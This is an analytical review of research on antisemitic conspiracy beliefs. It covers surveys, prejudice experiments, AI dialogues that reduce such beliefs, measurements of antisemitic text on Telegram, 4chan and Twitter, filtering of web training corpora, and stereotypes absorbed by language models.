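The more recent Yale Youth Poll surveyed 6,855 registered voters in the autumn of 2025 and the spring of 2026, as The Argument's *Who are America's biggest antisemites?* reports. Pollsters asked whether they agreed that American Jews have too much power, that American Jews are more loyal to Israel than to America, and that it is right to boycott Jewish-owned businesses over the war in Gaza. About 40% of voters aged 18 to 22 agreed with at least one of these statements, compared with 26% of those over 65.

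Among all voters, supporters of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris agreed at nearly the same rate. Among those under 35, 50% of Trump voters and 32% of Harris voters agreed, as did nearly two-thirds of people who called themselves extremely conservative. These figures don't measure conspiracy belief, because a respondent who only supported the boycott counts the same as one who believed Jews have too much power.

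### Whether one conspiracy belief supports the next

People who believe one conspiracy theory are more likely to believe another, even when the subjects are unrelated. One explanation is that the beliefs support each other. Someone who thinks officials covered up one plot has little reason to trust their denial of the next, and each new theory looks like further evidence against the officials. At the extreme, a person would hold a closed belief system in which every theory confirms the rest and no outside evidence counts. Antisemitism would fit easily into such a system, because someone who believes in Jewish control can blame Jews for every plot.

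Norwegian surveys partly support this idea. Among the students, belief in a Jewish plot and belief in a Muslim plot each correlated above 0.5 with average belief in 14 other theories. Across three samples, the two beliefs correlated with each other at 0.33 to 0.36, a moderate relation in which they share only a little over a tenth of their variation. In an earlier survey of mostly American Neopagans, Dyrendal and two colleagues found that beliefs about Jewish and Muslim plots were only weakly related to other conspiracy beliefs.

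The American data also look too varied to reflect a closed belief system. About half of the participants in the survey by Rabb and colleagues endorsed at least one antisemitic theory, but only 23% endorsed three or more. Believers also gave different reasons. Of the claims that 112 people made in support of the Great Replacement theory, 60% were each made by only one person. Language models grouped the claims, and a coarser method would have found more overlap. Even so, the believers appear to have shared a conclusion and supplied their own arguments for it.

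If beliefs support each other, weakening one should weaken others. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this after two attacks on American political figures. Days after the attempt to assassinate Trump in July 2024, some participants discussed their suspicions with a language model that argued against them. When another gunman threatened Trump two months later, these participants had about half the odds of believing that the truth would stay hidden from most people.

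The second test was less encouraging. After the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, the same kind of conversation lowered conspiracy beliefs about the killing by about 7 points out of 100. It had no detectable effect on beliefs about an attack on a Michigan church a few weeks later (an estimated change of half a point). Participants scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, but this result was barely statistically significant. One conspiracy belief can apparently support another, but weakly enough that people can give up one theory and still accept the next.

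### Whether conspiracy claims cause prejudice

A correlation between conspiracy belief and hostility to Jews could arise because conspiracy theories make people dislike Jews or because people who already dislike Jews find the theories appealing. Jolley, Meleady and Douglas (2019), in *Exposure to intergroup conspiracy theories promotes prejudice which spreads across groups*, tested the first possibility in three experiments with British residents. They express their results as the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

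In the first experiment, 166 people read an article accusing immigrants of secretly working with terrorists, an article rejecting the accusation, or nothing. Those who read the accusation rated immigrants more negatively, by 0.50, than those who read nothing. The second experiment, with 173 people, used the false claim that Israeli intelligence had warned Jewish workers to stay away from the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001. Reading this claim raised prejudice against Jews by 0.39 compared with reading nothing and by 0.54 compared with reading the rebuttal.

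Readers of the claim were also less willing than readers of the rebuttal to vote for a Jewish candidate. The claim changed their feelings about Jews more than the traits they attributed to Jews, and they did not see Jews as less warm, less competent or less human.

The effect was at least as large for immigrants as for Jews, so the experiments provide no evidence that a conspiracy theory about Jews is unusually powerful. No group of participants read an equally hostile article that alleged no plot, such as one claiming that immigrants or Jews are rude or dishonest, so the results also cannot separate the effect of a conspiracy story from the effect of any accusation.

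The third experiment tested whether prejudice against one group spreads to others. Among 114 participants, those who read the claim about Jews felt 7 points colder towards them, on a 100-point scale, than those who read nothing. People who felt colder towards Jews also tended to feel colder towards twelve other groups, including Asians, Arabs, Irish people and the elderly. Jolley and colleagues used this pattern to calculate an indirect effect of the claim on each of these groups. But when they compared the two sets of participants directly, those who read the claim felt colder towards only one of the twelve, people on benefits.

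The evidence that hostility to Jews spreads to other groups is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers randomly assigned which article participants read, but not how participants felt about Jews. Those feelings may already have been correlated with attitudes to other groups, since some people rate every group coldly. The researchers also measured attitudes only immediately after the reading, so they did not test how long any change lasted.

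Conspiracy thinking and beliefs about Jews may influence each other. In experiments by the political scientist J. S. Lewis, exposure to conspiracy theories made American supporters of Joe Biden see Jews as more powerful. Among Trump supporters, neutral information about Jews increased conspiracy thinking, according to PsyPost's *Neutral information about Jews triggers conspiracy thinking in Trump voters, study finds*. If both results hold, the direction of influence depends on the associations people already have.

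### What happens when an AI argues against the theory

Removing a belief is another way to test what it causes. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers discuss a conspiracy theory of their choice with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The model responded to the evidence each person gave. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. Antisemitic theories looked harder to dispel because they are old and tied to prejudice.

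Rabb and colleagues ran an experiment with the 1,224 people in their survey who endorsed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory. Each participant described the belief and the evidence for it, then rated their confidence in a summary of the belief. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three conditions. In the first, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them out of the belief with facts. In the second, the model chatted with them about working from home. In the third, participants had the same chat and then saw a notice that an AI had judged their belief to be a dangerous conspiracy theory.

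The factual conversation lowered confidence by 13.1 points out of 100 compared with the chat about work, or 16% of the starting level, and by 9.3 points compared with the notice. The notice made the researchers' purpose obvious, so it should have worked about as well as the conversation if participants had only been trying to please the researchers. The conversation was somewhat less effective for people with the strongest antisemitic beliefs.

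Feelings towards Jews changed much less. Across all participants, the conversation raised favourability by about 1 point, which was not statistically significant. But among the 266 people who had rated Jews below 50 at the start, ratings rose by 7.3 points (25%) compared with the chat about work.

The researchers contacted all participants again after 35 to 44 days, and 896 replied. They estimated that 49% of the immediate change in belief remained, as did 53% of the change in feeling among those who were initially unfavourable. A simpler comparison of the original conditions still found an effect on belief but no significant effect on feeling in the unfavourable group. The lasting improvement in feeling is therefore much less certain than the lasting drop in belief.

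Rabb and colleagues conclude that conspiracy beliefs help to cause prejudice against Jews. This is plausible for people who already dislike Jews, although a conversation that corrects false claims may also improve feelings by presenting Jews sympathetically. Nearly four in five of the believers in the study had not rated Jews unfavourably to begin with. Some may have hidden their dislike, but others probably accepted a story about powerful Jewish families without feeling hostile to Jews in general.

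### From people to a text predictor

These studies describe differences between people, while a language model learns from the combined text of all the writers in its corpus. A survey counts each respondent once, but on the web a few committed people can publish thousands of posts alleging a Jewish plot, and many who would agree with them in a questionnaire never write about it. A weak correlation in a population could therefore correspond to a strong association in text, or the reverse.

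The psychological causes of conspiracy belief are the hardest part of this research to apply to language models. A model has no political influence to lose, so the feeling of powerlessness that Kofta and colleagues identified cannot affect it as it affects a voter. But that feeling could still influence a model through its training data. If people who feel powerless blame Jews online during crises, a model trained on their posts would learn that such accusations often follow descriptions of a crisis.

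A person who reads an article may believe it or reject it, but a base model trained on both the article and its rebuttal learns to predict both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had learned enough about antisemitic theories to argue against them in detail. Having learned a theory is therefore no sign that a model will endorse it. The important question is which kind of text the model produces after its trained values weaken.

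Believing conspiracy theories about Jews is distinct from disliking Jews, so researchers would also have to measure a model's conspiracy claims about Jews separately from its insults and its ratings of Jews.

The survey findings suggest an experiment on text. If writers who distrust the powerful often go on to blame Jews, a base model should assign that accusation a higher probability after a passage that expresses such distrust but names no group. If Imhoff is right that conspiracy belief has an intrinsic affinity with antisemitism, the increase should be larger for Jews than for Muslims or Roma. If Dyrendal is right that people blame the groups they see as powerful, the result should vary with the country and language of the text.

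## How antisemitic text online differs from other hate

Testing the first two premises requires counting posts, comments and articles. Several large collections of labelled posts are relevant to the first premise, that much antisemitic text online offers explanations for events. Far fewer are relevant to the second, that hostility to other groups takes this form less often, because most of the collections cover only hostility to Jews.

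### Two shares and the lift

The most direct measure is the share of hostile texts about a group that allege a conspiracy. A share of 40% means little by itself, since nearly all hostility on some websites might take that form. Dividing the group's share by the share for all groups together gives the group's lift. A lift of 1 means that hostile texts about the group allege a conspiracy as often as hostile texts in general.

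The reverse share is the fraction of conspiracy texts that accuse the group. The two shares can rank groups in opposite orders. The table below describes an imaginary platform with 10,000 hostile posts, each aimed at one group, and 10,000 conspiracy posts. Of the conspiracy posts, 2,000 accuse one of these groups and 8,000 blame governments, companies or aliens.

| Target (invented numbers) | Hostile posts | Conspiracy-shaped | Share | Lift | Reverse share |
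|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 3.0 | 6% |
| Group B | 6,000 | 1,200 | 20% | 1.0 | 12% |
| All other groups | 3,000 | 200 | 7% | 0.3 | 2% |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 1.0 | 20% |

Hostile posts about group A are three times as likely as average to allege a plot. Yet conspiracy posts accuse group B twice as often as group A, because the platform carries six times as much hostility to B. A researcher who reported only the share of hostile posts about each group that allege a plot would therefore name A as the typical target of conspiracy theories, while one who reported only the share of conspiracy posts aimed at each group would name B.

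The share suggests how likely a language model is to turn to a story about a plot once it has begun to write something hostile about Jews. The reverse share suggests how likely it is to bring Jews into the explanation once it has begun to explain a bank failure as a conspiracy. The idea that a degraded model can apply the antisemitic story to almost any subject depends mostly on the reverse share.

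### Antisemitism and conspiracy theories on German Telegram

The best measurement of both shares for Jews comes from Telegram, a lightly moderated messaging service with large public channels. In *Codes, Patterns and Shapes of Contemporary Online Antisemitism and Conspiracy Narratives*, Steffen, Mihaljević and colleagues (2023) labelled 3,663 German messages from March 2020 to December 2021 for antisemitism, conspiracy theories, or both. They took random samples from 133 channels instead of searching for words such as "Jew", so the sample includes messages that refer to Jews only in code.

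About 14% of the messages were antisemitic and 36% contained a conspiracy theory. Among the antisemitic messages, more than 72% contained one, about twice the overall rate. Of the messages with a conspiracy theory, 29% were antisemitic. Based on the published percentages, only about 6% of the remaining messages were.

This supports the first premise for these channels, but part of the overlap comes from the definition of antisemitism. Steffen and colleagues extended IHRA's definition to cover "encoded antisemitism", statements that mention neither Jews nor Israel, such as some references to a "New World Order" or a secret elite. When a message names no target, coders often identify it as antisemitic by the plot it describes. Encoded antisemitism made up 72% of the messages labeled as both antisemitic and containing a conspiracy theory, compared with 23% of the antisemitic messages that contained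 no conspiracy theory.

By a rough calculation, if every message with the coded label is left out, about 48% of the remaining antisemitic messages contain a conspiracy theory, compared with about 31% of all remaining messages. The lift falls from 2 to roughly 1.5, so antisemitism and conspiracy theories still go together, but less closely.

Another coding rule has the opposite effect. It did not count a bare reference to an antisemitic theory as antisemitism, so a slogan from QAnon, a movement that believes in a secret cabal of child abusers, received only the conspiracy label. A reader who counted such references might put the reverse share above 29%.

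Steffen and colleagues found that only 26% of the conspiracy messages contained a full narrative, with an actor, a method and a goal. Another 13% contained only a reference, such as a hashtag. The coders still agreed fairly well on a test set of 445 messages, with agreement scores of 0.70 for conspiracy theories and 0.84 for antisemitism.

The main weakness is the choice of channels. The team began with 215 channels linked to protests against pandemic measures and kept those with a large amount of conspiracy theory or antisemitism. The coders knew this, and some said it influenced how they read ambiguous messages. The team also did not label hostility to Muslims, migrants or gay people, which might be just as conspiratorial in channels devoted to secret plots. The lift of 2 cannot rule this out because it compares antisemitic messages with all messages, most of which attack no ethnic or religious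 group.

### How the form changes with the news

Wiedemann and Wehrend found that 15.9% of the German Telegram posts they collected were antisemitic, compared with under 2% of those from Facebook. The number of Telegram posts alleging Jewish power and conspiracy rose after the Hamas attack, but their share of all the Telegram posts collected fell because accusations against Israel grew much faster.

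A language model labelled the posts, and its accuracy varied widely by category. On posts that an expert had already labelled, it was right about 77% of those it marked as conspiracy stories but only 18% of those it marked as insults. It missed nearly half of the real insults, but it wrongly marked so many other posts as insults that it reported about three times as many as there were. Such errors would make insults look too common, so they cannot explain why conspiracy stories outnumbered insults on Telegram.

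The share of conspiracy claims may have risen again as the war received less attention. *2025 Year in Review* (2026), by the American advocacy group Blue Square Alliance, covers 842 million online mentions connected with antisemitism. The group reports that discussion of Israel and the war declined during 2025, while claims about Jewish power and control increasingly appeared in everyday political talk. It calls this the year's defining shift.

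The subject of a news story seems to influence the form that antisemitism takes in the comments below it. Matthias Becker's Decoding Antisemitism project has studied such comments in Britain, France and Germany. The Alfred Landecker Foundation's *First Decoding Antisemitism Report* covers 1,244 Facebook comments on British newspapers' coverage of the financier George Soros, a frequent target of conspiracy theories. The project's researchers judged 15.2% of them antisemitic, and the rate was almost the same for the left-leaning *Guardian* as for the right-leaning *Daily Mail*. The rate was slightly higher, at 17.2%, among 1,272 comments on an official report about antisemitism in the Labour Party.

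The Alfred Landecker Foundation's *Decoding Antisemitism Report* found antisemitism in 25% of 3,780 comments by German readers on the trials of former concentration camp staff, nearly all of it implicit. The foundation describes the German pattern as a rejection of guilt, which need not involve a conspiracy theory. Decoding Antisemitism classed 7% of another 2,111 comments as antisemitic and gave comparisons of Israel with Nazi Germany or apartheid as typical examples.

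These rates measure how common antisemitism is in each set of comments, not how much of it is conspiratorial. They show that hostile comments from ordinary newspaper readers include a good deal besides claims of secret plots, and that much of this hostility is indirect, so a count of slurs would miss most of it.

### Studies that compare groups

The second premise requires the same measurement for several groups. *A Quantitative Approach to Understanding Online Antisemitism* (Zannettou, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2018) makes a partial comparison, using 67 million posts from /pol/, the "Politically Incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, and 36 million from Gab, a social network that welcomes users banned elsewhere. Both sites are lightly moderated and popular with the American far right. The data end in January 2018.

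The word "jew" appeared in 3.0% of the /pol/ posts and about 2% of the Gab posts, more often than "black" and less often than "white". In random samples of 100 posts for each word, the researchers found that 42% of the /pol/ posts with "jew" were hateful, as were 43% of those with "black". On Gab the figures were 42% and 28%, a difference that is barely statistically significant with samples of this size. By this measure, /pol/ was not clearly more hateful toward Jews than toward Black people, and a slur against Black people appeared there about three times as often as the main slur against Jews.

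Hostility to Jews may have been growing faster than other hate. Between the start and end of the collection, /pol/ posts containing "jew" rose by 64%, while total posts fell slightly and posts containing "black" fell by 11%. On Gab, posts containing "jew" grew about sixteenfold, twice as fast as the site itself. Not all of these posts were hostile, and Zannettou and colleagues did not classify them by whether they were conspiratorial.

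They also trained word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear around it, so that words used in similar ways get similar numbers. Starting from "jew", they found clusters of derogatory slang, nationalist slurs and religious hatred. Among nearly 7 million images, they found that the "Happy Merchant", an antisemitic caricature, was popular on both sites. These results suggest that open abuse and ridicule are a large part of antisemitism on such forums. But a conspiracy theory can use the same words, so the clusters cannot show how often posts alleged a plot.

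*A Group-Specific Approach to NLP for Hate Speech Detection* (Halevy, 2023) surveys computational research on antisemitism, including a study by Tripodi and colleagues of French books and periodicals from 1789 to 1914. The study used word embeddings to measure how closely words for Jews were associated with six kinds of antisemitic language: religious, economic, political, racial, moral and conspiratorial. These associations grew most between the mid-1880s, when Drumont published his antisemitic best-seller, and the Dreyfus affair, in which a French court wrongly convicted a Jewish officer of treason.

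The French study treats conspiracy as one of six strands of antisemitism, which fits the history better than a single story would. It also compares Judaism with other religions and finds a distinctive bias against it. But the study measures this bias by how closely sets of words are associated, so it cannot show what proportion of hostile French articles blamed Jews for an event, or what proportion blamed Protestants or Freemasons.

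The broadest comparison of modern hate speech found that it differs greatly by target. In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) combined English posts and comments from four existing datasets and sorted them by the group attacked. They had enough material for ten groups, including Jews, Muslims and Arabs, Black people, women and LGBTQ+ people. For each group, they trained a classifier to recognise hate against that group and tested it on hate against the others.

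Antisemitic hate speech is distinctive, but so is hate speech against most other groups. When classifiers trained on hate speech against one group were tested on hate speech against another, their performance often fell from above 70 to below 40 on a 100-point scale that penalises both missed hate and false alarms. They transferred best between groups of the same kind, such as two religious groups, and worst between groups defined by religion or race and those defined by gender or sexuality.

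Yoder and colleagues also listed the ten words that best distinguish hate against each group from the rest. The list for Jews is mostly names for the group, including a slur, together with "holocaust", "israel", "hitler", "gas" and "oven". It has no words for banks, the media or secret control. The list for Muslims and Arabs includes "terrorist" and "bomb". The list for Jews is the strongest evidence against the first premise, because it suggests that mockery or approval of the Holocaust distinguishes antisemitic hate from other hate in ordinary datasets.

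A list of single words favours terms that are almost exclusive to one group, so it can miss conspiracy stories about Jews, which share much of their vocabulary with ordinary politics, including words about banks, governments and newspapers. The original labellers also had to recognise a text as hateful and name its target, which is easier with a joke about gas chambers than with a calm paragraph about "globalists". The datasets therefore probably contain less conspiratorial antisemitism than the sites they came from.

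Yoder and colleagues also tested whether hate differs according to the power of the target and found that power made less difference than the type of group. They sorted groups by their actual standing in Europe and North America, with men, Christians and white people on the powerful side. The finding therefore doesn't count against the theory that people accuse Jews of plotting because they see Jews as powerful. That theory is about the power haters imagine a group has, even if the group has little in reality.

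A newer dataset covers more languages and comes close to providing the evidence needed for the second premise. *Mute Cods* (Laken, Marino et al., 2026) presents 5,750 Telegram messages in English, Dutch, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, which experts labelled for hate speech, conspiratorial tone, vaccine conspiracies and theories of population replacement. Researchers could use these labels to measure how often hate and conspiracy occur together in each language. To calculate separate shares for Jews and migrants, they would also need a label for the target. Even then, the results would apply only to similar channels, because the messages come from 87 channels already known for conspiracy or extremist content.

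### How often conspiracy texts turn to Jews

Estimates of the reverse share vary widely. The figure for German protest channels was 29%, but *On the Globalization of the QAnon Conspiracy Theory Through Telegram* (2021) found that only about 6,000 of 4.5 million messages in 161 QAnon groups and channels belonged to a topic about the Jewish community. That is a little over 0.1%, even though QAnon has many antisemitic themes.

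Most of the gap probably comes from the method. The QAnon study used software that groups messages by their vocabulary, so a message accusing the Rothschilds in a discussion of vaccines would probably count under vaccines. Some of the messages in the Jewish topic were also not hostile. *Hidden in plain sight*, a study of QAnon forums on Reddit, explains that such counts can miss so much because users may tone down their views by telling conspiracy stories instead of attacking Jews directly. The true figure for QAnon is probably well above 0.1%, but neither study gives it.

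The targets of conspiracy theories also change with time and place. In *Uncovering Conspiratorial Narratives within Arabic Online Content*, Mohdeb, Laifa and colleagues (2025) collected 1,641 Arabic documents about conspiracy theories, about three-quarters from Facebook and the rest from one blog. Software sorted them into six themes, one of which the researchers called Judeo-Masonic. The others were gender and feminism, geopolitics, government cover-ups, the end of the world and climate manipulation.

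From 2010 to 2016, the most frequent words included "Jews", "Zionism", "Rothschild" and "banks". From 2017 to 2023, all four were absent from the list, which instead included "women", "feminism" and "NASA". Mohdeb and colleagues connect the change to the end of the Arab Spring, the pandemic and the growth of movements for gender equality. The collection is too small and uneven to represent Arabic websites as a whole, but it suggests that the prominence of Jews in conspiracy writing can change, even in a region where stories of a Jewish plot are familiar.

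Far-right channels on Telegram accuse several groups at once. *Recontextualized Knowledge and Narrative Coalitions on Telegram* (2024) describes a cluster of linked channels that engages more openly with antisemitic conspiracy theories than any other in its data. Some of these channels claim that Jewish cabals commit ritual murder, a revival of the blood libel. Others allege a gay and transgender "agenda", a plan to exterminate white people through immigration, or a plot by the Illuminati, a secret society dissolved in the eighteenth century. Hostility to transgender people on these channels therefore also takes the form of conspiracy theories.

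Links between theories are typical of conspiracy writing in general. *Still very much dead and alive*, a paper on contradictory conspiracy beliefs, cites a large network analysis by Miani, Hills and Bangerter (2022) as support for the idea that such theories reinforce one another. They compared conspiracy texts with ordinary texts about the same events and found that the conspiracy texts covered a wider mix of topics and had more connections with one another. Each conspiracy text was less cohesive, but the texts were more similar to one another. A conspiracy article about a plane crash, for example, might also bring in vaccines, banks and a presidential assassination.

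Dense links between conspiracy theories could help a reader or a model move from any of these subjects to a story about Jews. But Jews would have a special role in the network only if antisemitic theories connect the others more than theories about governments or Freemasons do. Researchers could test this by removing every text that mentions Jews, openly or in code, counting how many links disappear, and repeating the test for other supposed plotters. Miani and colleagues measured the density of the whole network, so their result is equally consistent with Jews or the American government being at its centre.

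### What the choice of texts does to the counts

Search words can change the measured rate of antisemitism more than the platform does. Of the 6,941 Twitter posts from 2019 to 2021 in *Antisemitic Messages?*, 18% were antisemitic. The rate was 11% among posts found with the word "Jews", 13% for "Israel", and 88% for a slur that combines "Zionist" and "Nazi". It was only 34% for an older slur for Jews, because many people who used that slur were objecting to it.

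Posts with the slur that combines "Zionist" and "Nazi" made up 8% of the collection but 37% of its antisemitic posts. The slur was rare on Twitter as a whole, with tens of thousands of uses a year compared with millions for "Jews", so the collection greatly overrepresents antisemitism that compares Israelis with Nazis. The coders recorded which part of IHRA's definition each post met, including the part that covers myths of Jewish control. But the published labels only separate antisemitic posts from the rest, so the share that involves conspiracy myths can't be calculated from them. The larger version that Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025) used in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, with 11,315 posts, has the same two labels.

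CyberWell, a group that monitors antisemitism, reports in *Online Antisemitic Election Narratives* that 91% of the posts it collected on the 2024 American election fell under IHRA's example about Jewish power and other stereotypes. The figure doesn't measure how much antisemitism in general involves conspiracy theories. The group's searches included "ZOG", short for "Zionist Occupied Government", the name of a conspiracy theory, which made such theories more likely to turn up. IHRA's example also covers dehumanising claims that involve no plot.

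Searching for "Jew" or "Israel" misses coded stories. Wiedemann and Wehrend collected their posts this way, so they may have undercounted conspiracy theories on both platforms. Such searches also return many texts that discuss antisemitism without endorsing it. *How toxic is antisemitism?* (2023) found that nearly all the Telegram texts it examined on the subject supported antisemitism, while Twitter users often discussed it without endorsing it. It also reports that automatic toxicity scores have trouble with coded antisemitism.

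Moderation affects which kinds of antisemitism remain online to be counted. A study on Belltower.News, a German site that reports on the far right, found that conspiracy theories made up the largest part of the antisemitism on mainstream platforms. The study suggests that moderators recognise slurs and threats more easily than stories about hidden influence, and remove them more often. If so, a high conspiracy share on Facebook or YouTube partly reflects what the companies delete. Slurs are easier to find on unmoderated forums such as /pol/, where people who hold the same views have less reason to disguise them.

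Crises can distort the counts as well. Comerford and Gerster, cited by Halevy, found that antisemitic posts on French and German channels increased sevenfold and thirteenfold between the start of the pandemic and 2021. Other research in Halevy's survey links the Greek financial crisis to claims that Jews had caused the world's economic troubles. Steffen's messages all date from the pandemic, and nine-tenths of Wiedemann and Wehrend's Telegram posts date from after the Hamas attack. Both collections may therefore contain more explanation and less routine abuse than posts from an ordinary year would.

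Collections that cover only antisemitism cannot test the second premise. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,410 reports of antisemitic incidents at American universities. One-third of them involved historical antisemitic symbols or ideas, a category that includes swastikas as well as conspiracy theories. Without a matching figure for incidents against Muslim or Black students, we can't tell from these data whether one-third is high or low.

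There is reasonable support for the premise that conspiracy stories make up a large part of antisemitic text, though their share varies with the platform and the news, and they are hard to see in general hate speech datasets. The premise that antisemitism relies on conspiracy stories more than other prejudices do is plausible but untested. Yoder's team did not label conspiracy stories when it compared targets of hate, and Steffen's team, which did label them, did not compare targets.

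A study that compares antisemitism with other hatreds has to treat coded language consistently. Researchers who study antisemitism often count "globalists" as a reference to Jews even when the writer names nobody. They rarely have to decide whether "replacement" refers to Muslims or "agenda" to gay people. If a study decodes language about Jews but takes language about other groups literally, it will make antisemitism look more conspiratorial than other hatreds, whether or not it is.

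*The Schwurbelarchiv* (2025) presents a suitable dataset of 40 million German messages and over 3 million transcribed audio recordings from more than 6,000 Telegram groups and channels. Coders could take a random sample, mark the target of every hostile message and any plot it alleges, and calculate the lift for each targeted group. The archive comes from circles interested in conspiracy theories, so the shares would be too high for the web as a whole, but the comparison between targeted groups would use the same channels, dates and coding rules.

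## What reaches training corpora and what models absorb

Researchers study Telegram channels or 4chan because they expect to find hostility there. Developers of language models collect text from a much wider sample of the web and discard much of it before training. The rates of antisemitism on those platforms therefore don't apply to a training corpus.

### How developers build a corpus

Most large corpora begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that automated programs collect. Each monthly snapshot contains 200 to 300 terabytes of text, and the one from late 2020 covered 2.6 billion pages.

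Developers use software to identify each page's language and keep pages in the languages they want. They also drop pages that are probably useless, such as very short ones. Many then apply a quality filter based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model was trained on Wikipedia, pages that read like an encyclopaedia get low perplexity, and developers can discard pages that score high.

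Other filters target offensive material. C4, a corpus Google researchers designed to train the T5 model, leaves out pages that contain words from a list of obscenities. Blocklists cover whole websites. *GlotCC* (2024), a corpus for minority languages, uses a blocklist that marks 3.5 million web domains as adult. It labels pages from those domains but lets users decide whether to remove them, mainly because the list includes some sites by mistake.

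Developers may also remove duplicates. C4 contains no exact copies, but about half the documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's LLaMA model, are duplicates. Removing exact copies reduces the weight of a text that many sites reproduce word for word, as some do with the *Protocols*. It doesn't remove retellings by different writers, and a model is more likely to learn a general pattern from varied retellings than from one repeated text.

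### Where hostile text survives

Filtering text with a word list can remove offensive vocabulary but leave hostile content. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) searched ten open corpora for toxic language, using both a list of terms and a classifier that scores each sentence. The list flagged 0.01% of documents in C4, while the classifier flagged 5.75%. C4's creators had already deleted pages with obscene words, so little remained for a list to match. In C4's 154 billion tokens, the paper counted only 47 general obscenities, but also about 158,000 offensive terms for minorities that the filter had missed.

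Some of the classifier's hits are surely false positives, but a filter based on a list of obscene words would miss a passage that blames Jewish bankers for a war without using any of those words.

Filtering web pages by perplexity, a common proxy for quality, removes much of the sexual content but does little to reduce the share of hate speech. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) randomly sampled 1% of the files in the late-2020 Common Crawl, which left 5.8 million pages after language filtering. They divided the pages into three equal groups by perplexity. Pages with at least three sexual terms made up 1.36% of the whole sample but only 0.42% of the most Wikipedia-like third. One hate speech classifier flagged 4.02% of all pages and 3.47% of that third. Another flagged slightly more in that third (5.77%) than in the whole sample (5.24%).

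Perplexity measures how closely a page's language resembles the reference text, regardless of what the page claims. An essay in complete sentences about a secret world government might well pass a perplexity filter more easily than a string of slurs, though Luccioni and Viviano did not compare the two.

Blocklists remove only the sites that someone has listed. In 2023, The Washington Post examined the websites in C4 and found white supremacist and anti-trans sites, as well as Russian propaganda. Their presence reveals little about how much of the corpus they make up. C4 draws on 15.7 million domains, and half of them supply fewer than 1,000 tokens each. The New York Times, the most common source, accounts for less than 0.05% of the pages. If hostile text is scattered across millions of small sites, removing the notorious ones will leave most of it.

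Hostile text can also enter training corpora through links. OpenWebText, a recreation of GPT-2's training data, consists of pages that Reddit users linked to. Most of its popular domains are news sites, but *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found that documents shared on forums that Reddit had banned or quarantined were more likely to be toxic.

### What the audits counted

Luccioni and Viviano estimated that between 4.0% and 6.4% of pages contained hate speech, depending on which of three methods they used. The totals were similar, but the methods often flagged different pages. A search for listed terms mostly found racial slurs. One classifier flagged many pornographic pages that mentioned violence against ethnic groups.

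Elazar and colleagues found that the share of documents containing toxic language ranged from 1% to 16.5% across corpora, and was highest in OpenWebText. A document counted as toxic if the classifier flagged any sentence in it, so longer documents were more likely to be counted. A collection of academic papers reached 10.5%, nearly twice the rate for C4, but its typical document is about twenty times as long. The percentages therefore don't show how much of a corpus is hateful, or which corpus is worse.

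Both audits cover data behind older models such as T5 and GPT-2, and filters have changed since. Elazar and colleagues complained in 2023 that OpenAI and Google disclosed little about the size, sources or contents of their training data. The audits' counts are a poor guide to the training data of the leading models of 2026.

Neither audit measured the amount of antisemitic conspiracy narratives. The closest thing to evidence is Luccioni and Viviano's remark that one of their classifiers, HateSonar, also detected "racially-charged conspiracy theories". One of the two HateSonar examples they print accuses Jews of carrying out a plan in America and Europe. So the raw crawl contained some of this material, but the quantity is unknown.

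Open corpora make a proper count possible. Elazar and colleagues built a tool that searches a corpus for combinations of words and counts the matching documents, and they ran it on more than 35 terabytes of text with a single machine. *Dolma* (2024) introduces an open corpus of three trillion tokens and reports using the tool to inspect it.

Researchers could use the tool to retrieve every document that mentions Jews, Muslims, Freemasons or another group, and draw a random sample for each. Coders would mark which documents are hostile, which allege a plot and which merely report or refute one. The last label is essential because histories of the *Protocols* share much of its vocabulary. Researchers could then calculate the lift for each group and the share of hostile text about that group that alleges a plot.

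The reverse share needs a different sample. If researchers searched only for names of groups, they would miss every conspiracy text that blames a government or a company. They would have to start from events, such as bank failures and epidemics, find texts that blame them on a plot, and record whom each text accuses. They should also count every duplicate, since the model trains on each copy. Labelling would probably be a bigger obstacle than computing power, since even trained annotators often disagree about conspiracy texts.

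### Hidden portraits in well-behaved models

Researchers can also examine the finished model to find out what it absorbed. They have to ask indirectly, because assistants usually avoid openly offensive statements about Jews.

In *From Myth to Model* (2026), Gal Gutman and Michael Gilead had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo produce 252 names for Americans aged 18 to 80, half of them Jewish, such as Ethan Katz, and half not, such as Tyler Johnson. According to The Jerusalem Post, they then told the model to imagine itself as a novelist good at matching names to character traits, and to write a biography of about 100 words for each name.

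The researchers removed the characters' names and all references to religion, then asked GPT-4 Turbo, the Chinese model DeepSeek and 378 people to rate the characters on dozens of traits, according to The Times of Israel's *AI models are absorbing antisemitism from humans, study says*. Characters who had begun with Jewish names were rated more competent, privileged, dominant, self-controlled and obsessive, and less warm and likable. The human ratings followed the same pattern, even though the raters didn't know the names. The researchers replicated the findings with DeepSeek-V3 and a model from the French company Mistral.

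This is the envied position that Fiske and colleagues described, which Jews share with Asians.

Gutman and Gilead then asked which famous fictional characters fitted the profile. The answers included Sherlock Holmes, the drug lord Walter White from *Breaking Bad* and Michael Corleone from *The Godfather*. The researchers describe such characters as master manipulators and connect them with the antisemitic image of the puppet master. They also told several models that they were studying prejudice and asked which social groups people associate with these characters' traits. All of the models named Jews.

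These last steps are weaker evidence than the ratings. Sherlock Holmes solves crimes, so seeing him as a puppet master requires some interpretation. A model prompted with the word "prejudice" may name Jews because its training data included descriptions of the stereotype. That would not show that the stereotype affects its other answers.

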